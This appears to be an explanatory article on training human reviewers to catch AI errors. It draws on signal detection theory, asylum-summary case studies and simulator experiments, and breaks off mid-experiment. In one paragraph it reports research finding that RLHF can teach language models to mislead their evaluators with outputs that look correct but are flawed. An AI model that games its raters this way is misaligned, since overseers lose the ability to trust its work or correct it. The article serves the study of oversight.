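# Training human overseers to recognise AI failure modes

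## Human reviewers, AI failure modes and how detection is measured

Organisations that use AI systems for consequential work usually appoint reviewers, whom researchers call overseers, to check the systems' outputs or actions and correct or stop them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervening, and judges its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a reviewer who carefully reads every output but lets the bad ones through is ineffective. Research on which errors reviewers miss, and what training can do about them, ranges from studies of cockpit simulators and airport X-ray machines to studies of language models.

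### Where people review AI output

Case decisions are one such setting. Since April 2026 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has given its asylum caseworkers summaries that a large language model writes from interview transcripts, some more than 50 pages long. The caseworker who decides the claim also reviews the summary. Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament in the written answer *Asylum* (2026) that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that specialists removed 9% of the summaries from the pilot as inaccurate or incomplete. After the rollout, the ministry's experts failed 22% of a sample of 203 summaries at a first check, the Electronic Immigration Network reported in *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* in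 October 2026.

In medicine the reviewer is often a specialist who could do the task alone. One system can also have several reviewers, who do not all see the same things. Gaube and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI tool marks suspect regions on head scans and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency doctor reads each scan with the marks visible, a senior radiologist later audits the decisions, and a safety officer monitors the tool for drift, a change in its performance over time.

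Software developers review the changes that a coding model proposes before merging them into a product. People overseeing AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or an email account, review actions instead. A manager might have to approve a payment before the agent makes it, or might only read the log the next morning. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that live review is the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

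### Four failures and what reveals them

A failure mode is a particular way in which an AI system goes wrong. Its error pattern is the regularity that makes it recognisable, in the inputs that trigger it or in the output. A failure mode becomes a known limitation once somebody has found and documented it, even if its error pattern is still unknown. For example, a reader may learn from a manual that summaries can lack relevant information but still not know which summaries to suspect.

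One AI failure mode is the invented citation. For example, a language model drafts a legal memo and supports a point with a court ruling that does not exist. The reference includes plausible parties, a court and a year, so it may not look odd. The reviewer finds the error by looking up the ruling, which takes a minute or two and is usually enough to show whether it exists.

A reviewer can catch a wrong calculation without an outside source. If the memo gives the total of 18, 21 and 12 months of residence as 61 months, redoing the sum shows that it should be 51. The only difficulty is that people seldom redo sums that look finished.

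An omitted fact is harder to spot. If an asylum claimant mentions an earlier arrest on page 31 of the transcript and the summary leaves it out, the summary reads just as smoothly. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that readers cannot see an omission unless they already know what should be there. The only remedy is to go back to the transcript, and the pilot's summaries did not cite where in the transcript a statement came from. The Home Office's quality checks are also lenient on omissions. Its marking form includes a score for whether the summary left out the most important facts, but Illingworth found that a poor score on that criterion alone cannot fail a summary. The pilot did reject summaries for missing information, so the 9% and the 22% are based on different criteria and do not show a trend.

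The last example is a slight bias visible only across many cases. A system might recommend approval for 70% of applicants from one group and 66% from another group with equally strong claims. Each refusal may look defensible on its own. An auditor would need roughly 2,100 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. A reviewer who handles one file at a time cannot find it, so Gaube and colleagues assign the monitoring of fairness between groups to people who work with aggregate data over days or weeks. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) note in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that detecting unfairness also requires choosing a standard. Two candidates are equal approval rates and equal error rates, and the same system can meet one and fail the other.

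These differences limit what any training can do. A reviewer who has seen one invented citation has learned a check that will work on the next one, but they learn very little from seeing one biased refusal, because it looks like any other refusal.

### How reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. For example, a radiologist might adopt the category an AI tool suggests for a mammogram without weighing the image. The EDPS recounts a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with such suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name, as Laux and Ruschemeier discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

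Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error consists in following a system's recommendation although it is wrong. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a 1992 study by Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated checklist told pilots in a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, against one quarter of the pilots who worked from a traditional checklist. An omission error consists in missing a problem because the system did not raise it, as when a pilot on autopilot overlooks a slow drift in altitude that the altimeter plainly shows, because no alarm has sounded. (The term describes the reviewer's mistake. The omitted fact in the asylum summary is the AI system's mistake, though a caseworker who misses it because the summary is silent has made an omission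 error.)

Complacency means checking an automated system less often or less fully than the task requires. A caseworker who starts to skim transcripts after a month of sound summaries has become complacent. The Home Office has some reason to watch for this, because caseworkers with summaries in its pilot got through transcripts 23 minutes faster on average. Illingworth observes that the time saved is time not spent reading the transcript, which would expose an error. None of the 11 caseworkers whom the evaluators interviewed about the tool felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but this is weak reassurance because people cannot report an influence they have not noticed.

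Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people never consult the contrary evidence available to them. In the strong form, they know of it and follow the machine anyway. On their account, there is no automation bias if no contrary evidence was available. A reviewer can also miss an error in a different way, by reading everything carefully but not recognising the error when the evidence is in plain view. More time or stricter accountability might help reviewers who did not check the evidence, but will probably do less for those who checked it and saw nothing wrong. Training in failure modes is meant to help this second group.

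### Hits, false alarms and d'

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1950s to study how people pick out signals from noise, can measure a reviewer's performance with two rates. The hit rate is the share of actual errors that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. Both are needed because a reviewer who flags every output catches every error. Langer and colleagues propose the theory as a general framework for human oversight, and *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports experiments that applied it to people checking information that an AI system had extracted.

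Two separate things lie behind the two rates. One is sensitivity, or how well the reviewer tells errors from correct outputs. The other is the criterion, or how much suspicion the reviewer needs before flagging something. A jumpy reviewer and a relaxed one can have the same sensitivity and very different hit rates. The usual measure of sensitivity is d' (pronounced "d-prime"):

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

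Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, 84% becomes about 1, 69% about 0.5, 50% exactly 0, 31% about −0.5 and 16% about −1. A d' of zero means the reviewer does no better than chance.

Suppose a reviewer checks three different sets of 200 summaries. In each set, 100 summaries contain an error and 100 are sound. The numbers below are invented.

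| Stage | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 50% | 16% | 0 − (−1) = 1 |
| After a general warning | 69% | 31% | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 |
| After practice on examples | 84% | 16% | 1 − (−1) = 2 |

In this made-up case, the reviewer catches 19 more errors after the warning, but d', which measures how well the reviewer can tell bad summaries from good ones, stays the same. The reviewer has only become more suspicious of every summary, including the good ones, so the hit rate alone would make the training look like a success. Practice on examples does improve the reviewer's ability to tell good summaries from bad in this case.

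Extra suspicion produces more false alarms for each additional error caught when errors are uncommon. If 9% of 1,000 summaries are flawed, as in the Home Office pilot, the warned reviewer in the table catches about 17 more errors than before and raises more than 130 additional false alarms. That may still be worthwhile where a missed error could send someone back to persecution, but an organisation should know whether its reviewers have become better at detecting errors or just more suspicious.

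The measure assumes that the evidence for flawed and for sound outputs follows two bell curves of equal width, which real data only approximate. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no z value, so researchers adjust it slightly, for instance by counting 25 hits out of 25 as 24.5. Most importantly, someone must know which outputs were wrong. In ordinary work nobody does, so testers insert known errors, called planted errors, into the review queue. Without them, figures from live use are weak evidence of how well reviewers detect errors. Illingworth found that the inbox through which caseworkers can report a bad asylum summary received seven reports in four months. That number is consistent with a good tool, inattentive caseworkers or an inbox that people forget about.

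A single d' for a reviewer can also mislead. The same person may be excellent at spotting invented citations but close to chance at spotting omitted facts, and an average over both would hide the weakness. Sensitivity has to be measured separately for each error type.

### Warning reviewers and showing them failures

Organisations prepare reviewers by warning them about failures or by showing them failures, and the two are easily confused. Reviewers who are only warned hear in general terms that the system can fail, such as "summaries may be incomplete, so always check the transcript", but don't see it fail. When showing failures, the trainer gives reviewers real examples, or lets them encounter a failure in practice and then gives feedback. For example, a caseworker might compare ten summaries with their transcripts, try to find the four that lack an important fact, and then learn which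 ones they missed.

The EDPS recommends that training cover at least the system's workings, capabilities and limitations, the procedure for accepting or rejecting an output, and how to take back control. This minimum also includes a sample of cases in which the system's recommendations were wrong, and instruction on how to respond to at least the most common failures. The EDPS adds that reviewers may need to know whether to worry more about missed problems or false alarms, guidance that in signal detection terms concerns where to set the criterion.

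Reviewers often get a deployment briefing, a single session or document on a system's limits when it is introduced. It typically explains what the tool does, lists some general limitations, reminds staff that the decision remains theirs and tells them where to report problems. It may or may not include examples of failures. The Home Office's preparation is hard to classify because an outsider cannot tell whether any caseworker saw a faulty summary before having to catch one. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that all staff had been required to complete an "AI for all" learning package the year before, and that caseworkers had received comprehensive training on a companion tool, which searches country policy information, before its launch. The minister gave no detail on the package's content or length, as the campaigners at Open Rights Group complained. In *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum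 Decisions* (2026), the same group found that official accounts of the caseworkers' training conflicted.

Designers of such training therefore need to know which errors each kind of preparation helps reviewers catch. A warning might be enough for some error types. Practice on invented citations might help reviewers catch other invented citations but not omitted facts. Psychologists use the term "transfer" when training on one error type affects how well people detect types the training didn't cover. The extent of transfer matters a great deal because trainers cannot show reviewers failures that nobody has found yet.

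## Why an error type that reviewers have never been shown tends to pass

A reviewer has to do three things to catch an error. They must examine the part of the output where the error lies, recognise it as an error, and act on it by correcting, rejecting or reporting the output. The hit rate for an error type is the product of three shares:

hit rate = share examined × share of those recognised × share of those acted on

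Suppose a reviewer examines the relevant passage 90% of the time, recognises 90% of the errors of a familiar type there, and acts on 99% of those they recognise. They catch 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 80%, of the familiar errors. If the same reviewer recognises no errors of an unfamiliar type, they catch none of them. Giving the reviewer enough time to examine every passage would raise the catch rate for the familiar type from 80% to 89%, but the rate for the unfamiliar type would still be zero.

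Gaube and colleagues similarly divide the process into monitoring and intervening. In their framework, monitoring works if the relevant cues are available and the reviewer notices and correctly interprets them. To intervene, the reviewer then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible in the situation.

Each step can fail for reasons unrelated to the others. Examining is limited by how long people can pay attention. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an influential paper on people who supervise automated industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

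An experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, seems to show overseers failing to act on a model's bias. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. One group received recommendations from a model that took gender and nationality into account. The researchers warned this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each applicant's gender and nationality had affected the recommendation. The professionals still followed its advice as often as another group followed a model that ignored both attributes. Ignorance of the bias is a poor explanation, because the screen showed it. The professionals' pay depended on the performance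 of an applicant they had chosen. In later interviews and workshops, volunteers put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override the system. More practice at recognising bias would probably have changed little.

### When an error looks like correct output

Training in failure modes mainly affects recognition. Langer and colleagues use signal detection theory to describe how reviewers recognise both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect a reviewer's sensitivity, criterion or both.

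Gaube and colleagues combine this with psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which people judge something they cannot observe directly from cues that tend to accompany it. A reviewer infers that something is wrong from cues such as an odd date, a missing page reference or a paragraph that contradicts an earlier one. An error passes if it leaves no cue, or if the reviewer does not connect the cue with an error. Examples of failures can teach reviewers that connection, but they do not help with errors that leave no cue.

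Suppose that errors of some type look just like correct outputs to a particular reviewer. The two bell curves of evidence then lie on top of each other, so the same share of each lies beyond the criterion wherever the reviewer sets it. The hit rate therefore equals the false-alarm rate, and d' is zero. This is what it means to say that a reviewer "cannot detect" an error type. They will still flag a few of these errors, but no more often than they flag correct outputs.

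The d' for an error depends on how the reviewer works and what materials they have, so a d' of zero may not hold under other conditions. A reviewer who can't detect an invented court ruling by reading only the memo may find it obvious after looking the ruling up.

A worked example shows what this means for a review queue. A system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 40 contain an error of a familiar type and 10 contain an error of an unfamiliar type. The reviewer has a hit rate of 80% on the familiar type and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The unfamiliar errors look like correct outputs, so the reviewer flags 5% of those as well. (The numbers are invented; studies of airport screeners and radiologists have measured hit rates for familiar and unfamiliar targets.)

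| Outputs | Number | Share flagged | Average number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar error | 40 | 80% | 32 |
| Unfamiliar error | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Correct | 950 | 5% | 47.5 |

The reviewer raises 80 flags on average. Of these, 32 mark familiar errors, about 47 are false alarms, and 0.5 mark unfamiliar errors. The reviewer's d' is about 2.5 for the familiar type and zero for the unfamiliar type. If a tester pools all 50 errors, the hit rate is 65% and d' is about 2, which looks respectable even though the reviewer cannot detect a fifth of the errors.

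A general warning does little to help the reviewer catch unfamiliar errors. Suppose it makes the reviewer suspicious enough to double the false-alarm rate to 10%. The reviewer now catches about 35 of the 40 familiar errors and one of the 10 unfamiliar ones, and raises 95 false alarms. More suspicion would not improve the ratio of 95 false alarms to each unfamiliar error caught, because the reviewer cannot tell unfamiliar errors from correct outputs, and there are 95 times as many correct outputs.

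*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes a similar distinction about language models' confidence in their answers. A model can be right about how often it errs and still be poor at telling which of its answers are wrong. In a simulation in which 25% of answers were wrong, the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy well. Yet cutting the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones. The simulation concerns models, not people, but a reviewer who is told that one summary in ten is defective is in a similar position, because they know how many bad summaries to expect but not which ones they are.

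### How missed errors distort the review log

Organisations often plan training from a log of the errors reviewers have found. In the worked example, the log contains 32 familiar errors and, on average, 0.5 unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar type makes up about 1.5% of logged errors but 20% of actual errors. In about six batches out of ten, the log contains no unfamiliar errors.

Even 1.5% may be too high. A reviewer who flags an unfamiliar error by luck has no particular reason for the flag. If a colleague checks it and also sees nothing wrong, the log will record a false alarm.

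An organisation that divides ten hours of training in proportion to the log would give the unfamiliar type nine minutes. If the training then raises the hit rate on familiar errors to 90%, the next log will contain 36 of them, and the unfamiliar type's share will shrink further. The organisation would see its reviewers catching more errors, but it would have no sign that they were still missing the unfamiliar type as often as before.

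Bainbridge noticed a similar problem in records of designers' errors in industrial plants. People who had collected such figures were reluctant to publish them, partly because staff may report some types of error more readily than others. A review log has the same weakness, so an organisation needs another method, such as planting errors, to estimate what its reviewers miss.

### How fluent text removes cues

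A reviewer who has spent years checking other people's work has learned to recognise the signs of human error, but these can mislead when the writer is a language model. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) uses corrections of newspaper articles to classify the factual errors that people make. Characteristic types included wrong units and a slip peculiar to typing Japanese, in which a word is written with the wrong characters. Existing tests for language models' errors do not focus on these types. Skill at spotting wrong units may not help an editor notice an invented source.

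AI-written text also lacks many of the slips that alert readers to careless work. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), doctors commented on summaries written by people and by AI. They associated human writing with grammatical errors, choppy sentences and missing words, such as "inhalation of 100%" with "oxygen" left out, and mentioned a "lack of mistakes" in the summaries they suspected were AI-written. If sloppy prose and sloppy facts tend to go together in human work, a clumsy sentence is a useful reason to look more closely. Readers lose that cue when a model writes true and false sentences equally well.

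Polished writing may even make reviewers less likely to flag an error. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that a text's assertiveness skews how often people perceive factual errors in it. If a system's wrong outputs are more assertive than its correct ones, reviewers who respond to tone could flag the wrong outputs less often, giving them a negative d', which is worse than chance.

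*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a small study, shows how such an error can pass. Three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds. They tended to treat length and a large number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. In the last round, the researchers asked about things that did not exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. One chatbot correctly answered that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway, piecing them together from other documents. None of the evaluators reported this, although they belonged to the research team and knew the purpose of the experiment. Three evaluators are too few to establish how often such errors pass, and the chatbots date from early 2025. The study also lacks a false-alarm rate, so it cannot show whether the evaluators had trouble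 telling errors from correct answers or were lenient.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models to produce outputs that people rate highly, may add to the problem. Raters mark down the errors they recognise, so the training tends to remove those errors and leave the ones they overlook. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) raised the possibility of a model learning to give answers that look good to a careless evaluator but are systematically flawed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that this kind of training can teach models to mislead their evaluators. The evaluators in that study were experienced Python programmers and native English speakers practised in answering questions about texts, so inexperience does not explain the result. However, they only had to say whether an output was correct,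 and more detailed feedback might be more reliable.

Bainbridge described a mechanical version of the same problem, in which an automatic controller can "camouflage" a failing plant by compensating for each disturbance, so that operators see no trend until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. Designers of language models can follow this advice to some extent by making the text reflect how confident the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording of the explanation matched the model's own confidence. This improvement came from changing the output, without training people in failure modes. The change doesn't help when the model is confident and wrong, because the explanation will still sound confident.

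### What reveals an error

Whether examples will help a reviewer depends largely on what it takes to reveal the error.

| What reveals the error | Example | What the reviewer needs | What seeing examples can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | A drug dose that doctors do not use | Expertise in the subject | Where the system tends to go wrong |
| Comparison with a source | An invented court ruling | Access to the source and time to check | Which statements to look up |
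| Noticing an absence | A summary without an earlier arrest | An idea of what should be there | What the system tends to leave out |
| Statistics over many cases | A slightly lower approval rate for one group | Aggregate data and a standard of fairness | Very little for single-case review |

Domain knowledge lets a reviewer catch an error without knowing much about AI. The headache specialists warned against summaries that include doses studied in trials but not approved for clinical use. A neurologist may notice such a dose at once, while an expert in language models who knows little about headaches will miss it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that organisations typically assign review either to domain experts or to oversight experts trained to detect AI failures. Each kind of expert is likely to miss errors that the other would catch.

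Checking a statement against a source, such as looking up a court ruling, requires less expertise. But nobody looks up every statement in a long document, so the reviewer has to learn that the system invents rulings. A single good example might help a great deal here, and a specific warning ("it invents rulings") might work nearly as well, because the check exposes the error.

Omissions seem likely to be the hardest errors to spot, because the reviewer has to think of the missing fact themselves. Language models that review other models' work are indeed much worse at spotting omissions than wrong additions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), researchers gave models lists of answers with wrong entries added or right ones deleted. The models caught 71–86% of the additions and 10–15% of the deletions. With a stronger reviewing model and the full set of candidate answers in view, the size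 of the gap changed, but additions were still caught more often.

People may not share AI judges' particular difficulty with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compares its results for AI judges with an earlier study by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, but only between a quarter and a third of each. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and texts. An organisation that uses a second AI model to check for omissions may be giving it the part of the job it does worst.

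### Why single-case review misses statistical errors

Examples can help with the first three rows of the table, but they may not help with a slight bias across many cases. The system described earlier approves 70% of applicants from one group and 66% from another group with equally strong claims. Out of 100 applicants from the disadvantaged group, it refuses 34, when it would have refused 30 at the other group's rate. Four refusals are therefore due to the gap, but there may be nothing in the files to distinguish them from the other 30.

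A perfectly trained reviewer would know that the bias exists, which group it affects and how large it is. That would narrow the search to the 34 refusals, but their d' among those refusals may still be zero. If they flag every refusal, they catch all four errors but also raise 30 false alarms. If they flag half, they can expect to catch two errors and raise 15 false alarms. They could decide all 34 claims again from scratch, but then they would be redoing the system's work rather than checking it.

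A reviewer who sees only the finished refusal has nothing to compare it with, but two methods can supply a comparison. An auditor can compare outcomes across thousands of cases. Norton, in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, calls structured audits by demographic group the only reliable way to find such patterns in hiring. Alternatively, a tester can run the same file through the system twice, changing only the applicant's nationality. If the result changes, nationality influenced that decision.

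Even people with some aggregate figures can go wrong. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that people judging whether decisions are discriminatory overlook information they could infer but are not shown, and expect the groups to be equally represented in whichever list they see. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply for a job, and the employer accepts half of each. The accepted and rejected lists then each contain 40 men and 10 women. Someone who sees only the accepted list may suspect bias against women, while someone who sees only the rejected list may suspect bias against men, even though the acceptance rates are equal. Reviewers of aggregate data therefore need training too, but in rates and comparisons rather than in what individual errors look like.

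### How people catch errors they have never seen

One objection is that people do catch errors of kinds nobody has shown them. Every known failure mode was once new, and in many cases a person noticed it. At a 2025 seminar on human oversight, the computer scientist Motahhare Eslami described how ordinary users investigate and document harms that formal audits of algorithms miss, often by experimenting with a system and comparing notes (summarised in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues).

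Reviewers can catch an unfamiliar type of error if they have another way to detect it, which limits the claim that such errors tend to pass. A reviewer who independently adds up the months of residence will find a wrong total even if they have never known the system to make an arithmetical mistake. The output may also violate an expectation, as when a summary mentions a brother and the reviewer remembers that the claimant was an only child. A reviewer who knows what normal output looks like may notice a departure from it without being able to name the fault. In each case the reviewer already knows something that the output contradicts, so they can tell faulty output from sound output better than chance (d' is above zero).

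Eslami's users could also try the system repeatedly and pool their observations with other people's, which a reviewer with a queue may not be able to do. A caseworker who works alone and sees each file once has less to compare it with.

Each route also has limits. Complete independent checks can take as long as doing the task without AI. Bainbridge added that a computer may apply its rules to more factors at once, and faster, than a person can follow, so the operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor has "an impossible task" if the plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the work.

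Knowing what to expect and what is normal depends on experience, which can fade. Bainbridge argued that a person monitoring a complex process needs to know how it should behave, which takes special training or displays. Many operators in 1983 had this knowledge because they had once run the plant by hand, but later generations would not have done so. Caseworkers who join after the summaries arrive and have never worked through a long transcript on their own could lack the same kind of knowledge. Much later, Barry Strauch concluded in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* that the problems Bainbridge described persisted.

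### Training for faults that nobody has found

These routes matter most for failures that the trainers themselves do not know about. A simulator can show operators a rare fault that only the trainer knows about, but, as Bainbridge put it, "Unknown faults cannot be simulated", and even a fault that engineers predict may have effects nobody has observed yet. Practice in recognising known faults is therefore not enough to prepare operators for unknown ones. Bainbridge concluded that training should teach general strategies, not set responses to particular faults. Operators can practise these by solving problems with the information they have.

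A reviewer of AI output might write down the main facts of a case before opening the summary, or trace the three most important statements to their sources. Either strategy can reveal errors that casual reading would miss, even if the reviewer has no theory of how the system fails.

Bainbridge also doubted that written procedures could fill the gap, since they cannot cover every possibility, and found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Classroom teaching had a related weakness in Bainbridge's view, because people who learn theory without practising it understand little of it and soon forget it. These arguments come from a brief paper on process control, with some examples from aviation, and Bainbridge did not test them on reviewers of text. Trainers cannot supply examples of a failure they do not know exists, and this logical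 point carries over to reviewers most securely.

Training can also backfire. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's notion of irony, in which a solution makes the problem worse, to the human factors field's own reliance on training, procedures and design. Practice on known failures could have this effect if reviewers come to treat the examples as a complete list of possible errors. A reviewer drilled on invented citations might spend their few minutes per document checking citations and stop reading the argument. They would then catch more invented citations but fewer errors of other kinds. Testers can detect this only if they also measure how often reviewers catch error types that the training left out.

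### A strong and a weak form of the thesis

The claim that unfamiliar errors tend to pass has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, reviewers who have never been shown a failure mode cannot distinguish outputs that contain it from outputs that don't (d' = 0), so warnings, general experience and practice on other failures change only how many outputs they flag. In the weak form, reviewers may detect such a failure better than chance, but practice on examples would raise their d' for it, and by more than a general warning would.

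The strong form of the claim cannot hold for every error, because an independent check can expose any type of error it covers. It remains plausible for errors that fit everything the reviewer knows and that the reviewer does not check against a source. The weak form would be false if reviewers who had only been warned did as well as those who had seen examples, or if practice on one type of failure helped just as much with all the others. Neither form applies to slight biases across many cases, because someone who reviews one file at a time will miss them with or without examples.

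Hit rates alone don't show how well reviewers distinguish errors from sound work. The physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. If they also flagged 5% of sound messages, their d' was about 1.0 to 1.2, well above chance. If they flagged 30%, it was close to zero. A fair test of either form also has to establish which error types the reviewers had met before, since experienced reviewers may have learned on the job to recognise errors that no trainer showed them.

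## Simulator experiments: being warned of failures compared with experiencing them

Between 2006 and 2012, psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology published a series of experiments comparing being warned of failures with experiencing them. The volunteers supervised an automated plant. All of them heard in advance that the automation could fail, but only some experienced a failure during practice before the test. Those who did were much better at catching the same kind of failure later, but showed no sign of being better at catching a different kind.

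### The spacecraft task

The participants, all engineering students, supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. Five subsystems automatically kept quantities such as oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within a target range. Occasionally a part such as a valve or sensor broke, and an automated aid raised an alarm, proposed a diagnosis and listed the steps for dealing with the fault. The student then chose which repair to order, and the repair worked only if the diagnosis was right. Students also had to divide their attention between this work and two side tasks, recording a reading once a minute and clicking on an icon that appeared at unpredictable moments.

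The aid can fail by raising no alarm when something has broken (a missed alarm), or by raising the alarm but naming the wrong fault (a false diagnosis). A missed alarm can lead to an omission error, and a false diagnosis to a commission error. Students can avoid both errors by checking the tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the past few minutes, which show the true state of the system. Each reading is hidden until the student clicks on it, and disappears again after ten seconds. The computer logs every click, so the researchers know what each student looked at and when.

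Before they worked with the aid, the students spent about four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. They knew what a blocked valve looked like in the readings but had never seen the aid make a mistake. The experiments are therefore better evidence on whether people check the aid than on whether they can recognise an unfamiliar error when they see it.

### Missed alarms

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. The experimenters told everyone that the diagnostic aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. Half of the students (the warned group) then practised with an aid that caught all ten faults. For the other half (the experience group), the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten. To make sure these students noticed the missed faults, the experimenter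 had them record every fault and gave them feedback on their detection after each 20-minute practice unit.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the last.

| Event in the test | Error counted | Warned group | Experience group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm (fault 10) | Did not notice in time | 80% | 18.2% |
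| Second missed alarm (fault 13) | Did not notice in time | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| False diagnosis (fault 14) | Ordered the wrong repair | about 74% | about 74% |

The experience group also looked at more data while no alarm was on. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, these students called up about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the warned group.

The warned group improved between the two missed alarms without any retraining during the test, so experiencing one real failure seems to have helped them in a way the warning had not. Most of the students who overlooked the first missed alarm probably found out soon afterwards, because the fault kept pushing the readings out of range.

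These percentages come from very small groups. In the warned group, they are consistent with 8 out of 10 students at the first missed alarm and 2 out of 9 at the second. The group must have had 11 or 12 members, and the paper does not explain the difference. Even if two uncounted students had noticed the first missed alarm, the rate would still be 8 out of 12 (67%), compared with 2 out of 11 in the experience group. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

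It is also less clear why the experience helped. If extra checking protected the students, those who caught the first missed alarm should have checked more beforehand than those who did not. Bahner and colleagues found no such difference, but with about 20 people, that could easily be due to chance.

### Protection against one type of failure

Experiencing missed alarms did not measurably help students catch false diagnoses. During the first nine faults, students in both groups looked at about 60% of the readings relevant to verifying a diagnosis, and about three quarters of each group accepted the false diagnosis at the end.

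This makes sense because the two failures require different checks. To catch a missed alarm, a student has to look at the system while nothing seems to be happening, whereas catching a false diagnosis means checking particular readings against the proposed fault after an alarm has sounded. A student who has experienced a missed alarm has learned that there can be a problem without an alarm, but has no new reason to doubt a diagnosis. Researchers on warning systems make a similar distinction between compliance, which means acting when a warning sounds, and reliance, which means taking no precautions when it doesn't. They disagreed at the time about whether the two are independent.

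The final row of the table does not compare students who had experienced missed alarms with students who had not, because the false diagnosis came last, after both groups had experienced two. Checking during the first nine faults is a cleaner comparison, since only the experience group had encountered a missed alarm by then. The 74% is still striking, because every student had just worked with an aid that missed two faults, and most still accepted its diagnosis of the next one.

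Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the opposite pattern in an experiment published in 2006, which Bahner and colleagues summarise. The failures in training were false diagnoses. Students who experienced them later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they looked at no more data while the aid reported no fault. The finding about periods with no reported fault came from an exploratory analysis, which the 2008 experiment was designed partly to follow up. The 2006 results also concern how much the students checked, not how many failures they caught.

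The two experiments suggest that experiencing one type of failure protects people only against that type. But this conclusion rests partly on finding no difference between groups of 11 or 12 people, which are too small to detect differences reliably. If experiencing missed alarms had cut the share who accepted a false diagnosis from 74% to 40%, an experiment of this size would more likely than not have failed to detect the change. Bahner and colleagues also acknowledge contrary evidence from Muir and Moray, who found in 1996 that distrust did spread between separate functions of a system.

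Their practical advice is that training should cover every automated function and the ways each can fail. That is manageable for an aid with two functions, but a language model that summarises interviews can leave out a fact, invent one, attach a statement to the wrong person or get a date wrong, and each error calls for a somewhat different check. If the Berlin pattern carries over, a reviewer who once missed an invented citation would be more likely to look up citations, but hardly more likely to reread the transcript for omissions. This prediction extrapolates from two failure types to many, and from checking gauges to checking prose.

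### One earlier false diagnosis

A larger experiment tested whether experiencing one false diagnosis protects people against accepting another. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) recruited 88 engineering students, who had to pass a manual fault-finding test before taking part. The experimenters again told everyone that the aid was not perfect and to always cross-check its diagnoses. For half of the students, the session began with a false diagnosis. Anyone who accepted it could see that something was wrong, because the alarm light stayed red until they ordered the correct repair. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a false one that served as the test.

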